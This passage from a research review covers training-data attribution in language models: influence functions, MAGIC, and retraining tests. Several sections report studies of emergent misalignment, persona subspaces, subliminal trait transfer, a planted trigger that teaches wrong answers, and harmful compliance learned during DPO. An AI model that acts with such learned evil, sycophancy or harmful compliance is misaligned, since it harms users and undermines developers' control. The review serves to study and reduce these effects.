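They then counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in the training data. The logarithm of this count correlated with the causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,097 times for GPT-J, 1,998 times for OLMo-7B and 4,447 times for OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference, and relations with frequent enough pairs already tended to score highly at the first checkpoint examined, after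 41 billion tokens.

That last result is the most suggestive because it points to exposure rather than the model's general maturity. But Merullo and colleagues did not change how often anything appeared, and frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways. Countries and their largest cities, unlike stars and their constellations, appear in many kinds of writing and alongside many related facts. Either difference could help a linear map to form.

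Frequency is also hard to separate from how well the model knows the facts. In the final OLMo models, causality and accuracy on the relation were within 11 percentage points of each other on average. But OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 per cent of the time with a causality score of only 44 per cent, and those pairs occurred together about 21 times on average. One rare relation is not enough to separate the effect of frequency from that of accuracy, and three models are too few to show how the threshold depends on model size. An experiment would have to add or remove mentions of a relation while leaving the rest of the training data unchanged.

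If the thresholds are causal, many mentions of a frequent relation would be redundant, like the two alarm clocks. Suppose a relation's pairs occur together 10,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data. Removing half of those mentions would leave 5,000, still well above the threshold, so the map should still form.

### Documents that activate a feature

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace harmful traits to the text that produced them. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, also behaves badly on unrelated questions. In four open models, the team used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active after such fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on good advice. They then steered the models along these features and kept the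 features that produced misaligned answers.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for documents for 23 of these features. They used one million web pages from Dolma 3, an open corpus, as a stand-in for the four models' pretraining data, which the developers have not published. For each feature, they ranked the pages by an activation score, the feature's average activation over all tokens. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercion and control, and sarcastic political blogs.

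Unlike most attribution studies, Vetter and colleagues trained models on the pages they found. Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 pages made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. Producing misaligned behaviour was harder. For three of the features, they turned pages into pairs of prompts and answers, keeping the human writing but cleaning up its format. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58 per cent, in a version of Gemma 3 27B that also gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same pages, the rate for Gemma rose to 10.42 per cent, with under 10 per cent of answers incoherent. New pairs inspired by random pages gave 3.96 per cent, so the content of the pages mattered as well as the format.

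None of this shows which documents formed the features, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge. The models already had the features when the experiment began, so the 21 successes show that the pages can strengthen an existing feature. The human-written text did not cause misalignment, but this is equally weak evidence that such text played no part in forming the features. Pretraining starts from a model without the features, involves far more than 1,000 documents, and uses plain text, while these chat models expect prompts and answers. The direct test would be to add or filter out such pages during pretraining, but this required more computing resources than the study had.

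### Recruiting a direction or creating one

Fine-tuning data cannot have formed a direction that researchers could already extract before fine-tuning. The data may still recruit the direction, meaning that the model starts relying on it in situations where it previously did not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the best evidence that emergent misalignment works this way.

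Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to define a small subspace (a set of several directions) before any harmful fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7 per cent of answers misaligned. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 per cent of answers misaligned.

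The evidence for recruitment is strong in this model, but what the subspace represents is less clear. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in the training data, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. The random subspace probably also carried less of the model's normal activity, and Nadaf did not run a control matched for this difference. Recruitment also does not rule out that fine-tuning creates some new directions. The method of Vetter and colleagues detects changes only in features that the autoencoder already contains.

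If training recruits an existing direction, the documents that caused a bad behaviour and the documents that formed the direction behind it may come from different stages of training. A high influence score for a piece of bad medical advice could accurately reflect its effect on the behaviour. A developer could prevent the misalignment by removing that advice and still have a model with the same persona subspace, which another bad dataset could recruit. The origin of Nadaf's subspace remains unknown because the starting model had already been through both pretraining and post-training. Extracting the subspace from earlier checkpoints would narrow down when it formed, but would not identify the documents that formed it.

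## Why can a first-order prediction differ from what retraining shows?

Researchers usually compute influence scores long after a direction has formed, so the scores are weak evidence of how it formed. They can also fail at the simpler task of predicting how the finished model would differ if one document had been missing from training. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced such failures to five sources. They deleted one training example, retrained the network, and built a chain of intermediate models, adding one more of the assumptions behind influence functions at each step. The distance between the outputs of neighbouring models shows how much each assumption matters.

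### Five sources of disagreement

The warm-start gap comes from the choice of starting weights for retraining without the document. A cold start uses the original initial weights, while a warm start continues from the finished model's weights. Influence functions are closer to a warm start because they use only the slope and curvature of the loss at the trained weights. A neural network's loss usually has many minima, so the two kinds of retraining can end at different weights, whereas they would end at the same weights if the loss had only one minimum.

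Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Document A has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$ and document B has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2$. Training on both leads to $(1, 0)$, where both losses are zero. Retraining without A from those parameters (a warm start) changes nothing, because B's loss is already zero there. Retraining without A from zero (a cold start) raises $a$ and $b$ together and stops at $(0.5, 0.5)$. If $(a, b)$ were a representation direction, the cold start would show that including A turned it by 45 degrees. The warm start shows no effect, and A's influence score is also zero because A's gradient is zero at the trained parameters.

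The proximity gap arises because damping penalises moving the parameters and real retraining does not. Bae and colleagues compare damping to stopping training after a limited number of further steps.

The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If they resume training without a document, the model changes partly because the document is missing and partly because it has trained for longer. The effect of the extra training has nothing to do with the document, so on this point Bae and colleagues consider influence functions arguably more useful than retraining.

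The last two sources are approximation errors. Linearisation error comes from extrapolating along a straight line when the true response to a data change is curved. Solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian, which Bae and colleagues did with an iterative method called LiSSA.

The first three sources accounted for most of the difference in every kind of neural network tested, on tasks from image classification to language modelling. Linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. In a two-layer transformer language model, non-convergence contributed most. In logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum, all five sources were small. The networks were small by current standards, and each experiment deleted only 20 examples, one at a time.

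### What influence functions estimate well

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. With $\epsilon$ again standing for the extra weight on document $z$, the PBRF is

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) \;+\; \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

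The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, is zero when the new model's prediction on document $i$ matches the trained model's and grows as the two predictions differ more. For common losses, using $D_i$ amounts to replacing the correct answers in the training set with the trained model's own predictions. Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ in the second term rewards the model for doing worse on the deleted document. The third term is the damping penalty.

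The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it were made worse at predicting one document while its other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the best parameters are the current ones, $\theta^s$, whether or not training had converged.

On a dataset of handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with all three alternatives. For a simple fully connected network, the estimates correlated at −0.55 with cold-start retraining, 0.22 with warm-start retraining and 0.98 with the PBRF. Across five types of network, the correlation with the PBRF was between 0.81 and 0.99, while the correlation with cold-start retraining never exceeded 0.45.

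The PBRF is a reasonable target for estimating how a document would adjust an existing direction, but a poor one for studying how the direction formed, because it starts from a model that already has the direction and penalises large departures from that model. The comparison also concerned test loss, and the agreement may not carry over to directions. The divergence term limits changes in the model's outputs, but two models can produce similar outputs from different activations.

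### Ten copies of one document

Linearisation error was small in those experiments because they removed one example at a time. It can be very large when removing a group of redundant documents.

Suppose ten identical documents each pull a parameter $w$ towards 1, while a penalty pulls it towards 0. With $n$ copies, training minimises

$$\frac{n}{2}(w-1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}w^2$$

The slope is $n(w-1) + w$, and setting it to zero gives $w = n/(n+1)$, or 0.909 for ten copies. At that point, the gradient of one copy's loss is $w - 1 = -0.0909$ and the curvature is $n + 1 = 11$. The first-order prediction is therefore that removing one copy changes $w$ by $-0.0909/11 = -0.0083$. With nine copies, $w$ is 0.9, a change of $-0.0091$, so the prediction is good.

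The ten copies' scores add up to a predicted change in $w$ of −0.083, but removing all ten reduces $w$ to zero, a change of −0.909.

The error is even more striking for a direction. Suppose $w$ is the first coordinate of a difference vector $(w, 0.3)$, and other data fixes the second. The table compares the vector's actual turn with the turn predicted from the derivative of the unit direction.

| Copies removed | Predicted change in $w$ | Actual change in $w$ | Predicted turn | Actual turn |
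|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.008 | −0.009 | 0.16° | 0.17° |
| 5 | −0.041 | −0.076 | 0.8° | 1.5° |
| 9 | −0.074 | −0.409 | 1.4° | 12.7° |
| 10 | −0.083 | −0.909 | 1.6° | 72° |

None of the other four sources contributes here, because the loss has one minimum, training reaches it, and the calculation uses the exact curvature without damping. Each copy has a small gradient only because the other nine already keep $w$ close to 1. Removing each further copy changes $w$ by more, and removing the last one changes it by 0.5.

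Removing one document at a time and retraining would not solve this problem. Ten such experiments would each measure a change of −0.0091, for a total of −0.091, still a tenth of the true joint effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that a related group of training examples can have a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew as they removed more examples from a small image classifier's training data.

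Thousands of insulting posts in a pretraining corpus may be interchangeable in their effect on a toxicity direction, even though few are identical. To test whether such posts formed the direction, a researcher would have to remove nearly all of them, and adding up first-order scores works worst for this kind of change.

### Data order, optimiser memory and later data

The influence derivation treats the training set as unordered, but a real run trains on documents in sequence, and most optimisers store information about recent gradients. AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients (the first moment) and another of their squares (the second moment). A document can therefore keep changing the parameters after the model has finished training on it.

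This memory makes the order of the data matter more. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) compares short stretches of training that use the same documents in different orders. The leading difference between the results is proportional to the square of the learning rate without memory, but to the rate itself with memory, so lowering the rate reduces it more slowly. In replays from a single saved state, the variance due to order grew with the learning rate to the power of 4.00 for plain gradient descent, 2.00 with momentum and 1.83 with AdamW, close to the theory. Sweeney finds that this noise can be large enough for a single seed to reverse a close comparison between two fine-tuning runs, although repeated reshuffling can average it out over longer training.

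Attribution methods that follow the training run also need to account for the optimiser. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies mismatches with the training configuration as the main source of error in these methods, and corrects them with a version designed for AdamW. The error of the approximation itself depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

Later training can even reverse the sign of a document's effect. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied subliminal trait transfer, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's data even though the data never mentions the trait. Xu trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on lists of numbers from a teacher biased towards owls, and a control copy on lists from an unbiased teacher. Both copies then received the same further training, with no more data from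 the owl teacher. Xu designed three versions of this later training, two built from opposing directions and one from a direction at right angles to both.

At the end, Xu measured how much higher each model's log-likelihood was for the target answer than for a reference answer. The effect of the owl data is the difference in this measure between the exposed copy and its control after the same later training. Xu then repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B.

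| Later training | Effect in Qwen (mean of 7 seeds) | Effect in Llama (mean of 12 seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| First opposing version | −0.658 | −0.131 |
| Right-angle version | +0.008 | −0.017 |
| Second opposing version | +0.658 | +0.090 |

The three effects came in the same order in every seed of both models. In Llama, the early exposure left differences of nearly equal size in the trained parameters under all three versions, so later training changed the difference's effect on behaviour much more than its size.

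Much of the effect came through the optimiser's first moment. When Xu copied only the first moment from the exposed run into the control run, the control model's parameters, activations and outputs were unchanged at that checkpoint, so comparing activations there would have missed the effect. Further training on identical data then produced growing differences between the control runs with and without the copied moment.

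Xu engineered the three versions to produce contrasting results, and ordinary training produces less dramatic contrasts. Across six random data schedules for each of seven Qwen seeds, the effect was positive in 29 cases and negative in 13. First-order predictions that followed all eight later updates had the correct sign in every case, whereas those that followed only the first one, two or four updates did worse than simple baselines. First-order estimates can therefore work well over a short stretch if they include the training that actually follows. The experiments measured a preference in the outputs of models with about a billion parameters or fewer, but they show that the effect of early exposure may not be fixed until the later training is specified.

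In Xu's experiments, the later data stayed the same whatever the model had learned. This is not the case in reinforcement learning, where the model's own outputs become training data. Suppose a model is rewarded for a flattering answer early on, gives more flattering answers as a result, and is rewarded for those too. If a researcher removes the first reward but replays the recorded answers that followed, the later flattery stays in the training data. If the researcher instead lets the altered model generate new answers, much of that flattery may never appear. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* shows that researchers cannot, in general, infer the effect of a removal with newly generated data from its effect with replayed data, and includes a small example in which the two effects have opposite signs.

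### Differentiating through the whole training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, deal with much of this dependence by taking the derivative of the entire training run. Give each document $i$ a weight $\omega_i$, normally 1. Let $S_t$ be the complete state of training before step $t$, including both the parameters and the optimiser's memory. Each training step turns one state into the next, $S_{t+1} = h_t(S_t, \omega)$. By the chain rule, the effect of a document's weight on the final measurement $m$ is

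$$\frac{dm}{d\omega_i} = \sum_t \frac{\partial m}{\partial S_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \omega_i}$$

The factor $\partial h_t/\partial\omega_i$ is the document's immediate effect on the state, which is zero unless the model trains on the document at step $t$. The factor $\partial m/\partial S_{t+1}$ is the effect that a small change in the state $S_{t+1}$ would have on the final measurement, after all the later steps. MAGIC works backwards from the last step to the first, updating this factor at each step. TracIn replaces it with the gradient of the measurement at the checkpoint, as though training ended there.

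The predicted effect of removing a set of documents is the sum of their derivatives with the sign reversed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that, for a given measurement, calculating the derivatives once is enough to make this prediction for any subset of the data.

MAGIC avoids four of the five sources of discrepancy that Bae and colleagues identified, at least for small changes in the weights. It follows the training run from its actual starting point, so it does not substitute a warm start for a cold one. It needs no damping or Hessian inversion, and it does not assume that training reached a minimum. In tests that removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, its predictions had rank correlations with the actual losses of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned Gemma-2B. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the first and did no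 better than guessing on the second.

Even an exact derivative leaves linearisation error, because it is only a slope. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20 per cent, and they attribute the fall to curvature. For the ten identical documents, MAGIC would also predict −0.083 instead of −0.909. It would fail on documents A and B too. If training runs to convergence, any positive weight on A leads to $(1, 0)$, so the derivative at full weight is zero. The result jumps to $(0.5, 0.5)$ only when the weight reaches zero.

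Removing data at random is also a weak test of how well a method handles redundancy. If a training set contains ten copies of a document, a random 1 per cent sample will include all ten about once in $10^{20}$ draws. A high score on such tests therefore does not show that MAGIC can predict the effect of removing all the data from which a model learns a concept.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps. Those steps could matter most for a direction that forms early in pretraining.

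Long runs also cause numerical problems. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. As MAGIC worked backwards through a run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$. The numbers overflowed, leaving 44.7 per cent of the scores non-finite. Limiting the growth made the scores finite, but their rank correlations with retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22 in two seeds, which is close to chance. MAGIC worked much better over short windows, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 in four windows of 100 steps in a larger model. Such a window can show which data mattered during those steps, given the model at the start.

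Even a perfect MAGIC score applies to only one run, because the calculation fixes the initial weights and the data order. In the arithmetic models, the rankings of individual blocks of text were almost unrelated between seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging over runs with different seeds would give the expected effect for the training recipe, but each run needs its own calculation.

The compute required is particularly high for directions. Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. Estimating the full turn of a direction in a layer with 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 measurements, equivalent to more than 3,000 training runs. A researcher who already suspects a particular group of documents could retrain several models with and without those documents using far less compute.

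### Different counterfactuals give different rankings

Even with a perfect estimator, researchers must still choose which effect to estimate. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* separates approximation errors from disagreements that arise because two methods estimate different things. In the clothing-image experiment by Li and colleagues, the results depended on the choice of measurement as well as the data change and the training procedure. Ranking training images by their effect on the loss gave significantly different results from ranking them by their effect on the raw score for the correct class.

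When Li and colleagues kept the measurement, intervention and training process fixed, the first-order ranking agreed closely with the exact one for small changes and less well for larger ones. A researcher can therefore attribute disagreement with retraining to approximation error only if the retraining experiment measures the same effect as the score.

The choice of measurement also affected how well TracIn found planted training examples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions and planted examples that taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in certain contexts. TracIn's average precision in finding these examples was 0.48 when the measurement was the average loss on the model's whole response, and 0.87 when it was the score for the specific answer token. Removing the top 10 per cent of examples in the token-score ranking and retraining cut the attack's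 success rate from 80.9 per cent to about 5 per cent.

No measurement was best for every purpose. When the training set contained both wrong answers and mismatched explanations, scores based on the answer found the wrong answers with average precision between 0.64 and 0.94, while scores based on the explanation reached only 0.11 to 0.13. One gradient method found mismatched explanations with average precision of 0.60 when it used the explanation's loss, but only 0.24 when it used a measurement based on the answer. A researcher who measures a direction also has to choose a measurement that suits the purpose.

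### Explaining one particular model

One could argue that retraining is not the only legitimate standard, because someone investigating a deployed model may care about that model rather than the average of a hundred retrained models that nobody will use.

Ilyas and Engstrom defend this goal, which they call "single-model" attribution. They fix the initial weights, the data order and every other source of randomness, so any difference between two runs must come from the data. The goal is still counterfactual, because it is to determine how this run would have ended without certain documents. Researchers can test this by repeating the run without those documents, using the same seed and order. A well-supported result would justify saying that a document caused a change in this model, even if the same document would have had a different effect in another run.

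*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes a standard even less like retraining, for people who have the final model but cannot go back through its training. One copy of the model is trained further on the full dataset, and another on the dataset without one example. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the example from the effect of extra training. The difference measures how sensitive the final model is to the example, much as the PBRF does.

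This defence is convincing for claims about how a trained model would respond to further training. If an influence score predicts that more training on a set of posts would strengthen a toxicity direction, the right test is to train the finished model on those posts. The score can still be correct even if a model trained from scratch without them forms the same direction. Bae and colleagues make a similar case for finding mislabelled examples, which does not require predicting the exact effect of retraining.

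The defence does not extend to how the direction formed. Further training starts from a model that already has the direction, so it cannot show whether the direction would have formed without the documents. Single-model attribution can address that in principle, but only for one run. A derivative is also least reliable when the data change is large enough to stop the direction from forming. A developer choosing what to filter from the next pretraining corpus also needs to know what will happen under a new seed and data order, so an explanation of the previous model is not enough.

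## What happened when predicted influences were tested by retraining?

Influence scores can predict the effect of retraining poorly and still rank documents well enough to be useful. To test a ranking, researchers remove or add the highest-ranked documents, retrain the model, and compare it with a model retrained after removing or adding the same amount of data at random. They need the random comparison because removing any documents usually weakens training somewhat.

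Results are mixed. Researchers have used influence rankings to speed up or delay the formation of attention heads and to reduce harmful behaviour, but rankings have also done no better than chance. Most tests measured behaviour. Only one of those described below measured whether a concept was present in a network's activations, and it found no effect.

### Speeding up and delaying attention heads

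The clearest evidence about formation comes from MDA, which Chen and colleagues tested by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In each model, they chose one induction head and one previous-token head, and scored every training sample in a window of 700 to 1,200 steps around the time the head emerged. In the deletion runs, they masked the gradients of the highest-ranked samples, so the model did not learn from them but the data order stayed the same. In the augmentation runs, they inserted extra copies of the highest-ranked samples at a chosen step. They generally changed at most 10 per cent of the samples in the window, although one augmentation run used 12 per cent.

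To measure an induction head, the researchers fed the model random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each repeated once. The score is the average attention that the head gives, in the second copy, to the token that followed the current one in the first copy. It starts at about 0.1 and reaches 0.4 to 0.5 once the head has formed.

Deleting the top samples delayed or weakened the rise in the attention score, and duplicating them made it rise earlier. Random deletions and insertions had neither effect. In the 14-million-parameter model, Chen and colleagues also switched the head off and measured how much this hurt the prediction of a repeated token. The runs ranked in the same order on both measures, so the attention score reflected something the model used.

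Induction heads continue repeated patterns, and the top samples included XML files, LaTeX and one meaningless string repeated over and over. To test whether any repetitive text would have worked, Chen and colleagues built a stricter random baseline that matched the selected samples on entropy, domain, and repeated pairs and triples of tokens. The samples chosen by MDA still had the largest effect, so the ranking captured more than simple repetition.

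However, the deletion and augmentation runs eventually reached similar scores. The head's score also kept rising noticeably when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. They also replaced the high-influence samples from one stretch of training with ones from earlier or later stretches. These replacements worked too, and beat random ones by more than three standard errors. Chen and colleagues conclude that the head forms through steady accumulation, and that high-influence samples make it form sooner because they contain more of what is needed to form it.

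They also describe the deletion results as evidence that the samples are necessary, and the augmentation results as evidence that they are sufficient. By this report's definitions, the samples are not necessary, because the head formed without them. The augmentation runs did not test sufficiency, because the extra copies were added to a training set that would have formed the head anyway. The experiments support the conclusion that the samples contribute to how fast the head forms. Measuring halfway through the formation window would make this effect look much bigger than it is. If a head's score normally climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.5 between steps 1,200 and 2,000, and a deletion delays the climb by 200 steps, the score at step 1,600 is 0.3 without the deletion and 0.2 with it. By step 2,200 both are 0.5.

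Each comparison is a good paired test because the runs followed the official Pythia settings, including the seed and the data order. It is harder to know how much the results would vary with other seeds. Chen and colleagues tried different seeds for the ranking and found that the top samples overlapped heavily, but they did not retrain the models again for this check.

Measuring a single head can also be misleading. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's score fell by 0.26. Chen and colleagues suggest that other heads may have taken over that head's function. In the smallest model, no head's score changed by more than about 0.1.

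### Can new text with the same pattern do the job?

If the pattern in the top samples matters rather than the particular documents, new text with the same pattern should also make the induction head form faster. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the 2,000 highest-ranked samples from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate new text from each one. Chen and colleagues then inserted this text into the training data of all four models and measured the induction head at the end of the window.

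| Model | Synthetic samples added | Baseline score | Score with synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The score rose by roughly 10 to 16 per cent in every model. If the synthetic text was added to the normal data, extra training could explain some of the gain. At 1,024 samples per step, the smallest model received about 98 steps' worth of synthetic text and the largest only about 10. Their scores rose by similar amounts, so extra training is unlikely to be the main explanation for the largest model's gain.

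This experiment supports a claim about a kind of document, which is more useful to a developer than a list of individual documents. Strangely, though, templates from the 160-million-parameter model's own top samples raised its score only to 0.521, less than templates from the smallest model did. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the same patterns drive the head at every scale, but without repeated runs it is difficult to say whether a gap of 0.037 is more than random variation.

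It is also unclear how far the MDA results apply to directions. Induction heads are useful for predicting almost any text, which may be why the model could form one from a random 5 per cent of its data. A direction for a rarer property might depend much more on the documents that feature it.

### Does an unchanged probe mean that the causes are diffuse?

Of the early retraining tests, the one by Konz and colleagues comes closest to testing whether training data formed a direction. After they removed up to 10,000 images, probes could still detect snakes and "high-low frequencies", meaning a boundary between a finely detailed area and a smooth one. The networks were ResNet-18 classifiers trained on a tenth of ImageNet, or about 128,000 images. Konz and colleagues ranked the images by predicted influence using TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections and combines scores from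 several models, in this case 20. After each removal, they fitted new probes at the layer where both concepts were easiest to detect.

Accuracy held up even for sparse probes, which could use only a few of the layer's numbers and which the researchers had expected to be more sensitive. They took this to mean that the causes are spread over many images. They also noted that most images of a concept had similar influence scores, so removing some of them should not matter much.

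But the measurement could have missed a real change. Konz and colleagues tested the high-low frequency probe on only 20 images, so each image counted for 5 percentage points. The probes for a given network scored exactly the same however many images were removed from its training data, which they attributed to the small test set. The snake probe had 170 test images. A 10-point drop would have added 17 errors and probably been visible, but a 2-point drop would have added only three or four. The result is therefore decent evidence against a collapse of the snake concept but weak evidence against a modest decline.

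The probes were also newly fitted, a problem that a larger test set would not fix. Konz and colleagues left the probe's training set unchanged, so it still contained every snake image, including any they had removed from the network's training data. The probe could have combined general features, such as scales and curves, that the network had learned from other images. Its accuracy might then stay high even if the network had learned nothing specific to snakes.

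An insensitive measurement could also explain the null result, alongside redundancy and a poor ranking. Ruling it out would require a data change that ought to damage the concept, such as removing every snake from the network's training images. If a new probe still found snakes just as accurately, probe accuracy would be the wrong measurement for this question. If its accuracy fell, the original result would be much better evidence that the causes are diffuse. The usual random comparison would not settle this because it helps to explain an effect, and here there is none.

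### Filtering data to change behaviour

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four fine-tuning datasets known to cause emergent misalignment: bad medical advice, insecure code, maths solutions with mistakes, and extreme political opinions. Half of each dataset was harmful or wrong, and the other half was normal. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the most or least influential, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on the rest. They then had another language model rate the retrained models' answers for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100.

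In Qwen, removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the evil score on all four datasets. Training only on the top 10 to 20 per cent could make the model more evil than training on the full mixture. For the insecure-code dataset, training on the selected examples gave an evil score roughly ten times the score of about 1 from the full dataset.

Concept Influence did best for evil in Qwen, and the projection difference did best for sycophancy on the opinions and medical data. The Vector Filter worked well when the harmful examples resembled the trait, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes. This makes sense, because a wrong sum is unlikely to activate a direction for evil, even if training on wrong sums makes a model more evil.

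These tests measured only behaviour. Kowal and colleagues did not extract the direction again after retraining, so it may have been the same in every model. The datasets also made the ranking task fairly easy. When half the examples are plainly harmful, any method that can tell the halves apart should reduce the trait.

Rosser and Lee reported a similar test on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. It shows how well simple sorting can work. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 documents to remove, and retrained the model without them.

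| How they chose the documents | Share of removed documents that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC influence | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation changes | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 100% | 0.00% |

Removing training data at random cut misalignment by a quarter. The influence method cut it by a third, so most of its reduction came from having less data. A language model that simply read the documents worked best. Filtering by resemblance may be enough when someone has planted obviously bad data.

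The table also suggests that some harmful documents contribute more to misalignment than others. EK-FAC removed more of the risky advice than the activation method did, but left about twice as much misalignment. With 800 answers per model, this gap is too large to come from the sampling of answers alone, but it could reflect variation between training runs.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a study by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a harmful behaviour that nobody deliberately introduced. OLMo 2 7B learned it during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that uses pairs of accepted and rejected answers to teach the model to favour the accepted ones. Before DPO, the model refused requests such as writing false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

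To build a direction for this change, Goodfire took prompts that the earlier model refused and the later model answered. It ran both responses through the earlier model and averaged the differences between their activations. It calculated the same difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between that difference and the direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

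Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63 per cent, with no loss of performance on three standard tests of maths, instruction following and excessive refusal. Goodfire achieved smaller reductions with random removal, a language-model judge and a gradient-based method, although the judge and the gradient method gave larger reductions when it removed the fewest pairs. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in the top pairs reduced harmful responses by 78 per cent, with a small drop in maths performance. Twenty language models had generated the dataset, and leaving out the data from the worst four gave a reduction of 84 per cent.

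This is good evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the behaviour, but not that they formed the direction. Goodfire extracted the direction from the pre-DPO model, and steering that model along it already produced compliance when the request included a formatting instruction. Training on the pairs therefore probably led the model to use a direction it already had.

### When filtering did no better than random

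In their main experiment, Rosser and Lee tried to filter out ordinary habits of a chat model. They started from OLMo-3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on maths, code and instructions. They then fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of the developer's dataset, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They studied seven behaviours that became more common:

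- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the examples with probes, activation changes, EK-FAC and a language-model judge, then removed the top 10 or 25 per cent and retrained. Removing 10 per cent did no better than random removal for any behaviour except refusal, and removing 25 per cent gave largely similar results. Although fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", removing the top 10 per cent did not make the model less likely to tell users that their feelings were valid.

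One training run failed in a way that looked like a success. Filtering with a probe seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour, so it had learned little from fine-tuning. A researcher who measured only the target behaviour would have missed this.

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. The model may learn these behaviours from weak signals spread across nearly all the fine-tuning documents. Or it may already have learned them as part of an assistant persona, in which case almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style answers would bring them out.

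Several further tests favour the second explanation, at least for some behaviours. Fine-tuning only on coding problems made the model lean liberal and present both sides, although the problems were unrelated to either behaviour. When Rosser and Lee started the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", its behaviour moved towards that of the fine-tuned model without any further training. They also fine-tuned a version of the model from before mid-training, with four times as much training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, as expected if mid-training had already taught part of the behaviour. But the improvement was small, and the longer training may have contributed to it.

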